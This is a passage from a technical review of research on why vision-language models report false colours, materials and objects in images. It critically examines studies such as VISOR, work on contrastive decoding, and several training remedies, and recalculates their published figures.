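A model that fails the first two probably lacks usable visual evidence. One that passes them and fails the third can identify the colour but didn't use it to challenge the question. If the added instruction fixes the error, the model needed a prompt either to check the colour or to mention it, and its reasoning text might show which. The test would also need versions that state the true colour, because the instruction could make a model object to correct questions.

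Both explanations may often be partly right. In the counting experiments, false numbers misled the models most for larger groups of objects, where the true count was still the models' answer but had a lower probability. A weak visual signal can be enough for a model to answer a neutral question correctly, but not enough to stop it from accepting a user's false claim.

A model is sometimes right to give weight to what the user says, since the user may know the dog and the photograph may be blurred. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) warns against always forcing the visual answer and suggests that systems may instead need to signal disagreement, ask for clarification or abstain. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) found that simple fine-tuning to resist misleading users also made a model reject valid corrections. A model that has called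 the brown fur yellow should still change its answer when the user corrects it.

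## Do false attributes come from language expectations or from weak visual evidence?

Language expectations and weak visual evidence both seem to contribute, in proportions that differ between attributes. Colour errors are more common for words that a model already rates as likely before it receives the picture. Errors about materials show no such pattern, and for some materials the picture itself seems to make the wrong answer more likely. Most of this evidence comes from small open models. The study that argues most directly against language expectations bases its main claim on a correlation that was guaranteed to be high.

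### The language-prior account and contrastive decoding

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, blame hallucination on the language prior and on bias in the image-text training data, where some objects are very common or often appear together. They argue that both matter more when the image is unclear. In their example, a picture shows a black banana among other fruit. As they add random noise to the picture, the probability of "black" falls and the model's predictions shift towards "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas.

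If a model falls back on its expectations when the picture is degraded, its scores for a degraded picture provide an estimate of those expectations, which a system can then subtract. This is the idea behind visual contrastive decoding. For each candidate token, it computes

new logit = (1 + α) × logit(real picture) − α × logit(noisy picture)

where α sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. Suppose the real picture gives "yellow" a logit of 5.4 and "black" 5.0, while the noisy picture gives them 5.0 and 2.0. The new logits are 5.8 for "yellow" and 8.0 for "black", so the model now names the right colour.

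Subtraction can also promote a nonsensical token that scores very low for the noisy picture. The method therefore discards any token whose probability given the real picture is less than a tenth of the top token's. It needs no training, and Leng and colleagues reported gains of up to 7.4 points in F1 score on POPE.

The correction helps only if noise lowers the right word's score more than the wrong word's. On a negative query the right word is "no", so the noisy picture has to make the model more likely to answer "yes".

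Noise usually has the opposite effect, according to *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025). On one set of POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to 39.2% with the real pictures and to only 28.2% with noisy ones. A model that can't make out a dog tends to say there isn't one. Subtracting this bias towards "no" raised the share of yes answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. Half of POPE's questions have the answer yes, so these figures imply that the false positive rate, the share of absent objects the model said were present, rose nearly fourfold, from about 2% to about 8%.

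The same method lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0% on a harder set, where the model already answered yes too often. Yin and colleagues also matched the gains of contrastive decoding just by adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt.

The rule that discards improbable tokens accounts for other gains. In one case, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Random sampling would produce "yes", the wrong answer, about one time in eleven, but the rule removes it because it is less than a tenth as probable as "no". Always choosing the most probable token (greedy decoding) has the same effect and needs no second picture. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that greedy decoding produced captions with fewer false objects than two contrastive methods did, for all three models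 they tested.

Visual contrastive decoding pushed 96.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's wrong "yes" answers further towards yes, by nearly as much as it pushed the correct ones. Adding the same constant to the score of every question worked better than any of the three contrastive methods, raising accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%.

Other ways of building the contrast can work better for questions that aren't yes-or-no. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to pick the object in a picture from five options. Using a noisy picture for the contrast shifted the scores towards the true object for only 41.6% of questions, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. AvisC, which alters the model's internal representation of the image instead of adding noise, shifted the scores towards the true object for 98.3% of questions and raised accuracy to 83.1%.

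The failures of the noise method are weak evidence against the language-prior account, because a noisy picture may be a bad way to measure a model's language prior. In addition, all of these tests concern objects rather than attributes.

### The VISOR study

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a direct test of the account for attributes, along with a set of remedies that they call VISOR. They took their labels from VAW, a dataset in which annotators marked attributes as present or absent for individual objects. This gave 3,597 negative queries and 2,615 positive ones, which they put to three small open models. For each query, they recorded the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits twice, once with the real picture and once with a grey square. The false positive rates, in percent, were:

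| Model | Colour | Material | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.8 | 15.7 | 25.9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 31.6 | 19.5 | 25.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2 | 25.8 | 32.5 |

Material has the lowest rate overall, but the rates for some material words are far above average. For Qwen, the rate exceeds 40% for steel, rubber and paper.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that these errors come from the visual signal, not the language prior. On their account, the signal for colours and states usually favours the correct answer, but by too small a margin. For some materials, it favours the wrong answer or varies too much from picture to picture to be reliable.

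### A correlation that had to be high

The paper's central evidence is how strongly two logit differences correlate with errors on the negative queries. The difference with the real picture had a rank correlation of 0.755 for Qwen, 0.760 for InternVL and 0.835 for LLaVA. The difference with the grey square had correlations of only 0.177, 0.066 and 0.066, respectively.

But the sign of the real-picture difference is the model's answer, and on a negative query every yes is an error. The difference therefore separates errors from correct answers perfectly, whatever caused them. Its correlation stays below 1 only because the outcome has just two values. With perfect separation, the rank correlation over many queries is

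√(3p(1 − p))

where p is the share of queries that the model gets wrong. The false positive rates in the table imply that p is 25.5% for Qwen, 26.0% for InternVL and 36.7% for LLaVA. The formula then gives 0.755, 0.760 and 0.835, exactly the published correlations. Any model with the same error rate would produce the same figure, even if its answers were random.

The comparison is also uneven because the language prior is on both sides. In the Bayesian formula that Zhang and colleagues use, the real-picture difference is the image's contribution plus the language prior. It would be fairer to compare the prior with the image's contribution alone.

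Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on objects in captions in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* They measured how much the picture raised each token's log-probability compared with a run with the image features set to zero. Hallucinated objects tended to get less support from the picture, but the measure was only slightly better than chance at identifying them (0.588, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation), and the test covered 50 pictures. In LLaVA, average support from the picture fell from 0.39 in the first half of a description to 0.07 in the second. Language expectations may therefore matter more late in a long caption than in the single-word answers of the VISOR study.

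Two other results in that study have similar problems. Zhang and colleagues point to 278 colour queries for which the model leaned towards "yes" when shown the grey square and "no" when shown the real picture. None of these led to a hallucination, but none could have, because the selection includes only queries that the model answered correctly. The cases do show that a picture can overrule a lean towards "yes", but it would be more informative to know how often it fails to do so.

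In the other result, a classifier using only the grey-square difference was 58.5% to 59.0% accurate, barely above the 57.9% from always choosing the more common class. That 57.9% is the share of negative queries among all 6,212, so the classifier apparently predicts whether the attribute is present rather than which negative queries go wrong. If it were predicting errors on negative queries, always guessing "no error" would be right 63% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. Nobody would expect a model to know which jackets are leather without seeing them, so the classifier's low accuracy is weak evidence about whether the prior causes errors.

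The low correlations for the grey square are more meaningful because they are not low by construction. They imply that a randomly chosen error has a higher grey-square difference than a randomly chosen correct answer about 62% of the time for Qwen and 54% for the other two models, where 50% would mean no relation. Measured this way, the language prior predicts individual errors only weakly.

But the measurement may miss part of the prior. A model shown a grey square may answer that the jacket isn't leather because the image contains no jacket. A grey square also can't trigger the expectations that come from recognising a scene. Recognising a motorcyclist, for example, may lead a model to expect a leather jacket, and the VISOR analysis would count that expectation as part of the visual signal. Zhang and colleagues got similar results with black, white and random-noise images, but those images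 have the same two problems.

### Fewer false attributes without better sight

VISOR's remedy for colour and state, which Zhang and colleagues call calibration, changes only the rule for turning logits into an answer. The model now says yes if

δ(real picture) − γ × δ(grey square) > 0

where δ is the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit and γ is a number chosen in advance. Despite the argument against the language-prior account, this rule subtracts a language prior. It is contrastive decoding with a grey square in place of the noisy picture. For a yes/no question, the usual α of 1 is the same as a γ of 0.5.

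Calibration lowered the false positive rate for colour from 33.8% to 22.2% for Qwen, from 31.6% to 15.4% for InternVL, and from 47.2% to 29.8% for LLaVA. It lowered the rate for state by 6 to 7 percentage points for Qwen and InternVL but didn't change it for LLaVA.

If γ is positive, the rule can turn a yes into a no only when the model also favours yes when shown the grey square. Qwen's colour errors fell by about a third, so the language prior must have favoured the wrong answer in at least about a third of them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the prior does not drive attribute hallucination.

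The models did not get better at recognising colours, however. The published accuracies make it possible to work out the hit rates for Qwen, and from those d′, which measures how well a model tells present from absent attributes:

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, colour | Hit rate | False positive rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84% | 34% | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 87% | 38% | 1.4 | −0.4 |
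| Calibration | 72% | 22% | 1.3 | +0.1 |

Calibration makes Qwen more cautious and contrastive decoding makes it slightly less cautious, but neither improves d′. Calibration doesn't improve d′ in the other two models either. It changes from 1.47 to 1.46 for InternVL and from 1.01 to 0.98 for LLaVA. A stricter threshold can still be useful, but a fixed one for all colours might work just as well, as the constant did for objects.

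The paper's results for contrastive decoding are inconsistent. In the main comparison, the method raises the false positive rate for colour by about 4 points in all three models, but in a second table the rate doesn't change. For Qwen on materials, both tables give a rate of 15.7% with and without contrastive decoding. However, the accuracy and share of yes answers in the main comparison imply a rate of about 21% with contrastive decoding, and 23% with a related method that uses a misleading instruction instead of noise. The higher figures are more plausible because they match the shift towards answering yes that Yin and colleagues found.

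Zhang and colleagues treat the failure of contrastive decoding on colour as evidence against the language-prior account. But their own calibration method also subtracts a language prior, estimated differently, and it reduces the errors, so success seems to depend on how the prior is estimated.

For materials, calibration had no effect on Qwen or InternVL. It lowered LLaVA's false positive rate by 7.2 points but raised its false negative rate by 7.1 points.

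The second remedy, abstention, applies only to materials. For each material word, Zhang and colleagues compute a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the average logit difference (ignoring its sign) by how much the difference varies between pictures. The system declines to answer questions about words with a low ratio. When Qwen declined 14.2% of material queries, its false positive rate fell from 15.7% to 10.2%. When it declined 45.5%, the rate fell to 4.8%. If abstentions still count in the total, declining the same shares at random would have given about 13.5% and 8.6%, so the ratio does identify words that are more likely to produce false positives.

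The ratio doesn't explain why those words are risky. Zhang and colleagues present its correlation of −0.92 with the false positive rate across 46 material words as a strong result. But a word's false positive rate is just the share of its negative queries with a difference above zero. If those differences average well below zero and vary little between pictures, there can't be many false positives.

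### Better evidence about materials

Comparing words avoids this circularity because the grey-square difference does not depend on the real pictures. Across 49 colour words, those with a higher average grey-square difference tended to have higher false positive rates (correlation 0.42). For materials, the correlation was 0.03. Expectations therefore seem to explain some of the variation between colours but almost none between materials. The colour result also fits the finding that several models call a blank drawing of an apple red.

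For materials such as rubber, paper and leather, Qwen did not favour "yes" on average when shown the grey square, but it wrongly answered "yes" to 26% to 44% of the negative queries when shown the real pictures. The real picture seems to have made "yes" more likely, although part of the change may come from the picture containing an object to ask about.

Zhang and colleagues also converted the internal activity at each of Qwen's 36 layers into "yes" and "no" scores. For the most error-prone materials, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from about 35 near layer 17 to below 0.9 at the last layer. They infer that the model has useful evidence halfway through and loses it near the end.

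But a ratio of 35 isn't necessarily a sign of useful evidence, because it would also result if layer 17 gave almost the same score to every picture, making the variation tiny. A classifier trained on layer 28's activity provides better support. Using its output reduced the false positive rate by 10.8 points, while misses rose by 5.6 points. Applied to Qwen's overall rates for material, those changes would raise d′ from about 1.6 to 2.1. Layer 28 therefore seems to hold information about materials that the final answer doesn't use, though a trained classifier can also pick up the annotators' habits.

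In *FADE*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for objects but drew the opposite conclusion. They measured how much each part of a layer in LLaVA-1.5-7B raised the correct answer's score relative to the wrong answer's. On average, attention raised the correct answer's relative score, even on questions the model got wrong. The feed-forward blocks in layers 16 to 22 raised it by 8.4 when the model was right and lowered it by 3.5 when the model was wrong. Guo and colleagues identify these blocks as the source of language priors because earlier research found that such blocks store factual knowledge.

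The analysis covers 50 questions, only 10 of which the model got wrong. Feed-forward blocks process whatever attention has brought in from the picture, so they could push the model towards a wrong answer because the image was misread. The layer where an answer goes wrong therefore does not show whether language expectations or weak visual evidence caused the error. Weakening the block in layer 18 by 60% also raised accuracy on the hardest questions about COCO photographs only from 85.1% to 85.2%.

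**Adapters for single words.** The third VISOR remedy retrains part of the vision encoder by adding a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate one for each of six materials. Qwen's false positive rates, in percent, were:

| Material | Before | With its own adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 45.5 | 22.7 |
| Rubber | 44.4 | 27.8 |
| Paper | 41.9 | 19.4 |
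| Metal | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Ceramic | 32.5 | 27.5 |
| Leather | 26.0 | 14.0 |

The average for the six words fell from 38.1% to 23.9% for Qwen, from 44.7% to 32.8% for InternVL, and from 34.2% to 26.8% for LLaVA. A single adapter shared by all six words helped Qwen less and worsened the result for "leather".

The adapters appear to do more than make the models less likely to report a material. Over all material queries, Qwen's implied hit rate stayed at 71% while its false positive rate fell from 15.7% to 14.2%. The other two models' hit rates rose by 1 to 2 points as their false positive rates fell. These changes are small because the six words make up only 16% of the negative material queries. By contrast, preference training that updated only Qwen's language layers raised its false positive rate by about 2 points.

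This is the study's best evidence that the visual side needs improvement. It still doesn't prove that weak vision caused the errors, because a clearer visual signal would also help a model overcome a strong language expectation. Some words were also tested on very few queries. The percentages for rubber imply 18 negative queries, with errors falling from eight to five.

The steel labels are also open to doubt. Zhang and colleagues rechecked the 20 negative queries about steel that Qwen had answered with yes, and found that 18 of the objects looked metallic. If those 18 answers were not counted as errors, the false positive rate would fall from 45.5% to 4.5%. Some of the objects may really be steel, and others may be aluminium or another metal that looks the same as steel in a photograph.

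The adapter for steel reduced the 20 errors to 10. Since only two of the 20 were clear mistakes, at least eight of the ten answers it "corrected" were about objects that looked metallic. The adapter may have learned how the annotators use the word "steel", or it may just make the model answer "no" more often. The same check did not change the results for rubber, paper or leather, and errors on the five words other than steel still fell from 66 to 45.

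### Giving the language model the right attributes

If poor vision were the only cause, a model should stop making mistakes once it receives the true attributes in writing. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* by replacing each picture with a list of its contents and asking two sizes of LLaVA the same questions. The list raised accuracy on POPE's questions about objects to between 99% and 100%.

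For attributes they built a new test, QA-VisualGenome, with questions such as "Is the dog red in the image?" The list there includes the recorded attributes and relations as well as the objects. Accuracy on the attribute questions, in percent, was:

| Model | With the picture | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 64.67 | 68.29 |
| LLaVA-13B | 55.99 | 75.41 |

Jing and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder or the projector is the main cause of hallucination. This conclusion fits the results for objects and the larger model's 19-point gain on attributes. But the smaller model gained less than 4 points on attributes and still got almost a third of those questions wrong, even though it had been given the answers.

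If the correct answer to half of the questions is yes, the published accuracy and F1 scores imply that LLaVA-7B accepted 70% of the true attributes and 41% of the false ones when it had the picture. With the written list of attributes, it accepted nearly all of the true ones but also 63% of the false ones.

A general bias toward answering yes would produce this pattern, whereas an expectation about dogs or tables would not obviously do so. Reasonable doubt about whether the list is complete would also produce it. A table listed as brown may also be wooden, but a list of the objects in a picture looks exhaustive. Under either explanation, the model does not need visual input to make these errors.

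(The table in the paper also has a row for the language model before any training with images. Its 13B version scores exactly 87.90% on three different tests, which looks like a copying error.)

Jing and colleagues then tested the other two parts separately. CLIP, the vision encoder in LLaVA, matched pictures with a true statement instead of a false one 61.57% of the time for attributes and 83% to 87% of the time for objects, where guessing would give about 50%. The encoder's evidence about attributes may therefore be weak. But this test compares the whole picture with a sentence, while LLaVA receives a separate vector for each patch, so the encoder may provide more detail than CLIP's matching score reflects. LLaVA-7B did slightly better than CLIP on the attribute questions.

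To test the projector, researchers trained simple classifiers to name the main object from the image features before and after projection. Accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point at most, so the projector keeps most of the information about what an object is. The test didn't measure whether it also keeps information about attributes, such as the difference between denim and leather.

They also found that the projected image vectors have almost no similarity to the vectors of the words in the matching captions, and they suggest that this poor alignment may cause hallucinations. However, training the projector to increase the similarity didn't improve accuracy on attributes. LLaVA-7B scored between 60.95% and 64.26% in three versions of this training, compared with 64.67% originally.

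### Failing to see or failing to know

An individual wrong answer is easier to explain if researchers remove one possible cause at a time. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, do this for questions that combine a picture with outside knowledge, such as which country a building is in. They put each question through a series of checks:

1. They ask whether the picture shows the right building, and then whether it shows each of three wrong ones. The model has recognised the building only if it says yes to the first and no to the others. A model that guesses would pass at most 11% of the time.
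2. If the model recognises the building but gets the original question wrong, they ask again with the building's name in the question.
3. If the answer is now right, the model knew the fact but couldn't get to it from the picture. If the answer is still wrong, they record the fact as unknown.

One study tested four open models on two datasets, one about famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings and the other about plants and animals. Depending on the model and dataset, the model failed to recognise the subject in 6% to 26% of all questions. In another 13% to 21%, it answered correctly once it was told the subject's name. In the largest group, 37% to 64%, the model recognised the subject but still answered wrongly after being told its name. Wrong answers to questions about pictures therefore often have causes other than failed visual recognition.

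These proportions don't apply to attributes. Someone who recognises a building needs further knowledge to say where it is, but a model that recognises denim can already answer a question about the jacket's material. The recognition check would be useful for attributes because it catches models that always say yes as well as those that always say no.

The design also limits how much language expectations can show up in the results. Vo and colleagues discarded every question that any of the four models could answer correctly with a blank white picture, which removed the questions where expectations lead to the right answer. Expectations can still cause wrong answers to the remaining questions, but the study has no error category for them. If a model recognises a beetle and then guesses a typical beetle habitat, the study counts the mistake as an unknown fact.

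## Which training choices make false attributes more or less common?

Few controlled experiments report attribute errors separately. In those that do, models improved when researchers trained the vision encoder on harder examples, added descriptions of small regions to instruction tuning, or rewarded a model for finding planted mistakes in captions. The evidence on image resolution, the amount of training data and yes-bias comes almost entirely from tests of objects rather than attributes. Much of the evidence on model size comes from comparing released models, which often differ in several other ways.

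### Short captions and easy negatives

CLIP-style pretraining rewards an encoder for matching an image with its own caption instead of the captions of other images. Captions from the web are mostly short, and the other captions usually describe something unrelated. An encoder can therefore tell a man in a denim jacket from a plate of pasta without representing what the jacket is made of. Jing and colleagues suspect that this lets CLIP match images and captions accurately while missing finer details.

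The loss for one image is

L = −log [exp(I·T⁺/β) / Σ exp(I·T/β)]

where I is the image's vector and T⁺ is the vector of its own caption. The sum covers that caption and all the others. The dot products measure similarity, and β controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of 63 other captions, and β is 0.02. The loss is then 0.003, so training on this image barely changes the encoder. Adding one slightly altered caption with a similarity of 0.28 raises the loss to 0.32. To reduce the loss, the encoder must now represent whatever distinguishes the altered caption from the true one.

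Jing and colleagues had GPT-4 write altered captions, called hard negatives, by inserting one to three absent objects into a correct caption or removing one or two real ones. They also added two terms to the loss. One penalizes the model unless the true caption scores higher than every wrong caption by a set margin. The other penalizes it unless the altered captions score higher than the unrelated ones, since most of an altered caption is still right.

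They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with the improved encoder. In a separate experiment, they kept the original encoder and changed the instruction tuning by drawing boxes around two objects in an image and training the model to describe what was inside, using the objects' recorded attributes and the relation between them. The table shows results on their attribute questions, in percent. The hit rates and false positive rates follow from the published scores if the correct answer to half of the questions is yes.

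| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Accuracy | Hit rate | False positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7 | 70 | 41 | 0.8 |
| Encoder trained with hard negatives | 67.7 | 71 | 36 | 0.9 |
| Region descriptions in instruction tuning | 69.0 | 73 | 35 | 1.0 |

Both changes lowered the false positive rate without lowering the hit rate, so the models didn't just reject more attributes, true and false alike. The gains were modest, and both models still accepted more than a third of the false attributes.

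The encoder result is a little puzzling because the hard negatives changed objects, not attributes. Yet accuracy rose by 3 points on attributes and by less than 1 point on POPE's questions about objects. Perhaps the extra training on more detailed captions helped more than the altered objects did. We can't tell from the published ablation, which only removes the two margin terms, one at a time, and measures the effect on POPE. Hard negatives that replace "denim" with "leather" would be a more direct test.

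The same two models' attribute scores on AMBER also rose from 64 to 81. These figures deserve less weight because the models' overall scores, 73 and 81, can't both be averages of their nearly identical scores for objects, attributes and relations. AMBER's attribute score also rose to between 75 and 78 after the projector training that had slightly lowered accuracy on the other attribute test.

### Captions more detailed than the model's eyesight

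Training captions can also contain too much detail. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper that introduced LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that the model hallucinated much less in its descriptions when they raised the input resolution to 448 by 448 pixels. They questioned the common view that mistakes in training captions cause hallucination, and concluded that a model can tolerate a few mistakes but learns to hallucinate if many captions describe details that its input is too coarse to show.

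Suppose a caption correctly mentions a leather watch strap, but the strap covers so few pixels that its material isn't visible. Training still rewards the model for writing "leather", which it can only guess from the rest of the picture and the caption. After enough examples like this, it learns to name materials it can't see.

This hypothesis was not fully tested. Higher resolution could also help by giving the model better evidence when it answers, regardless of what it learned from the captions. On POPE, the higher resolution raised the 13B model's scores by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

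In the same year, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *HallE-Control*, varied the resolution more systematically. They trained a 13B version of LLaVA at three resolutions and counted false objects in its descriptions of 100 pictures:

| Input size in pixels | Descriptions with a false object | Mentioned objects that were false |
|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 79% | 21.7% |
| 224 × 224 | 74% | 19.3% |
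| 336 × 336 | 64% | 16.0% |

The descriptions stayed about the same length, so the model did not improve by writing less. Results for a 7B model show the same trend, but one of its rows is identical to the first row above, including the average word count, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

Zhai and colleagues also looked at where the unsupported objects in the training captions came from. GPT-4 had written the captions from lists of the objects in each picture and had not invented any. But some of the listed objects were so small or well hidden that even people had difficulty finding them, so a vision encoder probably couldn't detect them, even though the captions were true. This supports the hypothesis of Liu and colleagues, although it comes from inspecting examples, not from an experiment.

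Both studies mainly concern objects. Resolution could matter even more for materials, because shrinking a picture erases a weave or a grain but mostly preserves the average colour of a jacket. The size of that difference is still unknown.

### Removing the details a model can't see

Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, tested the role of caption detail by changing the captions and leaving the resolution alone. Their method, KnowAda, adapts each caption to the model that will learn from it:

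1. A language model turns the caption into questions, such as "How many limousines are parked underneath the track?"
2. The model that is about to be trained answers each question several times. A detail counts as unknown if more than 20% of the answers are wrong.
3. Gemini removes the unknown details or makes them vaguer, so that "three limousines" becomes "vehicles".

The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on either the original or the edited captions, then split its new descriptions into separate claims. As a control, they removed random details instead of unknown ones.

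| Training captions | False claims (human raters) | False claims (automatic) | True details covered (automatic) | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.4% | 47.2% | 33.7% | 109 |
| Unknown details removed | 17.1% | 33.7% | 25.8% | 55 |
| Random details removed | not reported | 34.7% | 23.9% | 55 |

Training on simpler captions clearly made the model's descriptions more accurate but less complete. Removing random details from the captions worked almost as well as removing the unknown ones, so the more obvious reading is that the model mainly learned to write shorter, safer descriptions. Yanuka and colleagues instead take the remaining difference of 1 point as confirmation that unknown details are harmful.

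The control is weaker than it looks, though. Each caption produced about 12 questions and LLaVA failed about six, so removing details at random would also have removed many of the unknown ones. A better control would remove only details the model could recognize. If false claims fell just as much, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

The experiment counts all false claims together, so a wrong number of ducks counts as much as a wrong colour. Its results apply to attributes to some extent, because the captions contain many of them, but can't show whether false claims about materials became rarer.

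### More instruction data, and more yes answers

Zhai and colleagues also trained LLaVA-7B on three amounts of instruction data, all written by GPT-4. The first two results columns, calculated from the published scores, show how often each model answered yes to the POPE questions whose absent objects are common ones. The next column covers free descriptions.

| Training examples | Yes, object present | Yes, object absent | Mentioned objects that were false | Words per description |
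|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 94% | 74% | 19.7% | 92 |
| 158,000 | 94% | 63% | 25.3% | 110 |
| 2.4 million | 90% | 89% | 23.3% | 297 |

(The original table seems to have the labels of its two scores for descriptions the wrong way round, which the figures above correct.)

Zhai and colleagues report mixed results on the amount of training data, though they conclude that more data increases hallucination if nobody checks its quality. Going from 80,000 to 158,000 examples made the model's descriptions worse but its yes/no answers better. The largest set, SVIT, is a different dataset, so its content changed along with its size. Training on it also made descriptions almost three times as long, and a smaller share of the objects in them were false than with 158,000 examples.

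The last row shows how much instruction data can damage yes/no answers. After training on SVIT, the model said yes almost as often when the object was absent as when it was present.

A shortage of yes/no questions in training can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues say this is why the original LLaVA tended to answer yes. Adding VQA-v2, a large set of questions with short answers, raised the model's MME score from 810 to 1,197 out of 2,000, and adding an instruction to answer briefly raised it to 1,324. Both were controlled changes to the same model, but VQA-v2 contains many other kinds of questions and MME tests many skills, so the gain doesn't measure yes-bias alone.

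Too many corrections can cause the opposite problem. Xiao and colleagues trained one model only on corrections, and it began to label objects as absent when they were there. None of these studies kept the pictures and the number of attribute questions fixed while varying only the share whose answer is yes, which would be a cleaner test of the effect of balance.

### Yes answers about objects behind a black patch

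*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models make more mistakes about a picture if they have trained on it. Its benchmark, POPEv2, uses 500 pictures from COCO's training set, which many developers use. In a copy of each picture, a black rectangle covers one object, such as a laptop, and people checked that no part of the object was still visible. The model has to say whether the object is in each version.

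LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes for 51% of the covered objects, and InternVL2-26B for 35%. Lan and colleagues got similar results by covering objects. Such answers don't by themselves show that training on the pictures did harm, since the surroundings alone can suggest a covered object, such as a laptop.

The supplement to *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* builds the same test from COCO's validation pictures, which it treats as new to the model. LLaVA-1.5 scored higher on this version. This is evidence of a training effect, but it comes from one early model.

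They also had LLaVA-1.5 describe its training pictures. Its descriptions contained many false objects, while the original training captions contained almost none. The researchers infer that the model did not simply copy mistakes from its data. But GPT-4 wrote those captions from COCO's annotations, and the score checks for false objects against the same annotations, so the captions were almost certain to score well. An object that is listed but too small to see would count as correct, and Zhai and colleagues blame such objects for hallucinations.

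### Is the bias in the output layer?

Li and colleagues then looked for the source of the false yes answers inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal vectors whether a picture contained a dog. On 177 pictures in which a black rectangle covered the dog, the probe for the last layer of image vectors was correct 94.9% of the time, while the model itself answered correctly only 80.8% of the time.

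Only the output layer comes after that layer, and it turns the final vector into a score for every token. Li and colleagues conclude that the information about the dog is available but the output layer fails to use it.

This finding may not locate the bias so precisely, for three reasons. The right answer was no for every test picture, so a probe with a stricter threshold for saying yes than the model's would score higher even if it could distinguish the pictures no better. The probe also averages the vectors from many positions, whereas the output layer receives only the vector at the last position, so the probe could use information that never reached the output layer. Finally, the gap of 14 points amounts to 25 pictures of one kind of animal.

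Their remedy, Obliviate, nevertheless retrains only the output layer, which has about 2% of the model's parameters. It works as follows:

1. The model describes pictures from its own training data.
2. Software finds false objects by comparing each description with the correct caption.
3. It cuts out the phrase around the first mention of each false object, such as "and a dining table".
4. Training makes these phrases less probable, while the model continues to practise on correct answers.

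The combined loss is

L = L(correct answers) + α × Σ log p(false phrase)

Lowering this loss makes the model less likely to produce the false phrases. The weight α has to be small. The method worked best at 0.02, and at 0.05 the model sometimes began to repeat itself.

The results on POPEv2 were as follows. The hit rates after training and the values of d′ are calculated from the published scores.

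| Model | Yes, object visible: before | After | Yes, object covered: before | After | d′: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95% | 82% | 51% | 16% | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 94% | 92% | 34% | 30% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96% | 92% | 22% | 10% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 95% | 85% | 36% | 10% | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from the models making fewer claims overall. LLaVA-1.5-7B made far fewer false claims about covered objects, but it also missed 18% of the visible ones, up from 5%. Three of these four models also became somewhat better at telling covered objects from visible ones, so making fewer claims doesn't explain all of the improvement.

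The effect on free descriptions varied a lot between models. The share of descriptions with a false object fell from 46.7% to 34.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 15.4% to 15.2% for Qwen2-VL-72B.

The evidence on attributes is limited and contradictory. MME's colour score rose from 115 to 153 out of 200 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B but fell from 155 to 142 for the 13B version. The colour test has only 30 pictures with two questions each, so four more wrong answers could account for the fall. These two results are not enough to support Li and colleagues' description of the method as promising for other kinds of hallucination.

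### Preference training depends on what counts as an error

Preference training can reduce false attributes only if the preferred answers have fewer of them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) builds its preference pairs automatically, counting an answer as hallucinated if it mentions any object that isn't in the picture. By this rule, calling a denim jacket leather is not an error, and training could even make such mistakes more likely.

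*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) instead orders the preferences by the strength of the visual evidence, and improves results on both hallucination and general benchmarks. In principle this should help with any property that depends on the picture, including colour and material.

Even for objects, the choice of preference data affects how often models hallucinate. Li and colleagues compared two earlier methods, POVID and HA-DPO, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Without either method, the model claimed to see 51% of covered objects, and 46.7% of its descriptions contained a false object. POVID lowered the share of covered objects it claimed to see to 37%, but the share of descriptions with a false object rose slightly to 48.1%. HA-DPO lowered these shares to 46% and 39.9%.

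The best evidence on attributes comes from training on preference pairs that contain wrong attributes. FINER-Tuning used such pairs and raised scores on detailed attribute questions for all four of its models. By contrast, the preference training in the VISOR study updated only the language layers and slightly raised the false positive rate for materials.

### Rewards for finding a planted error

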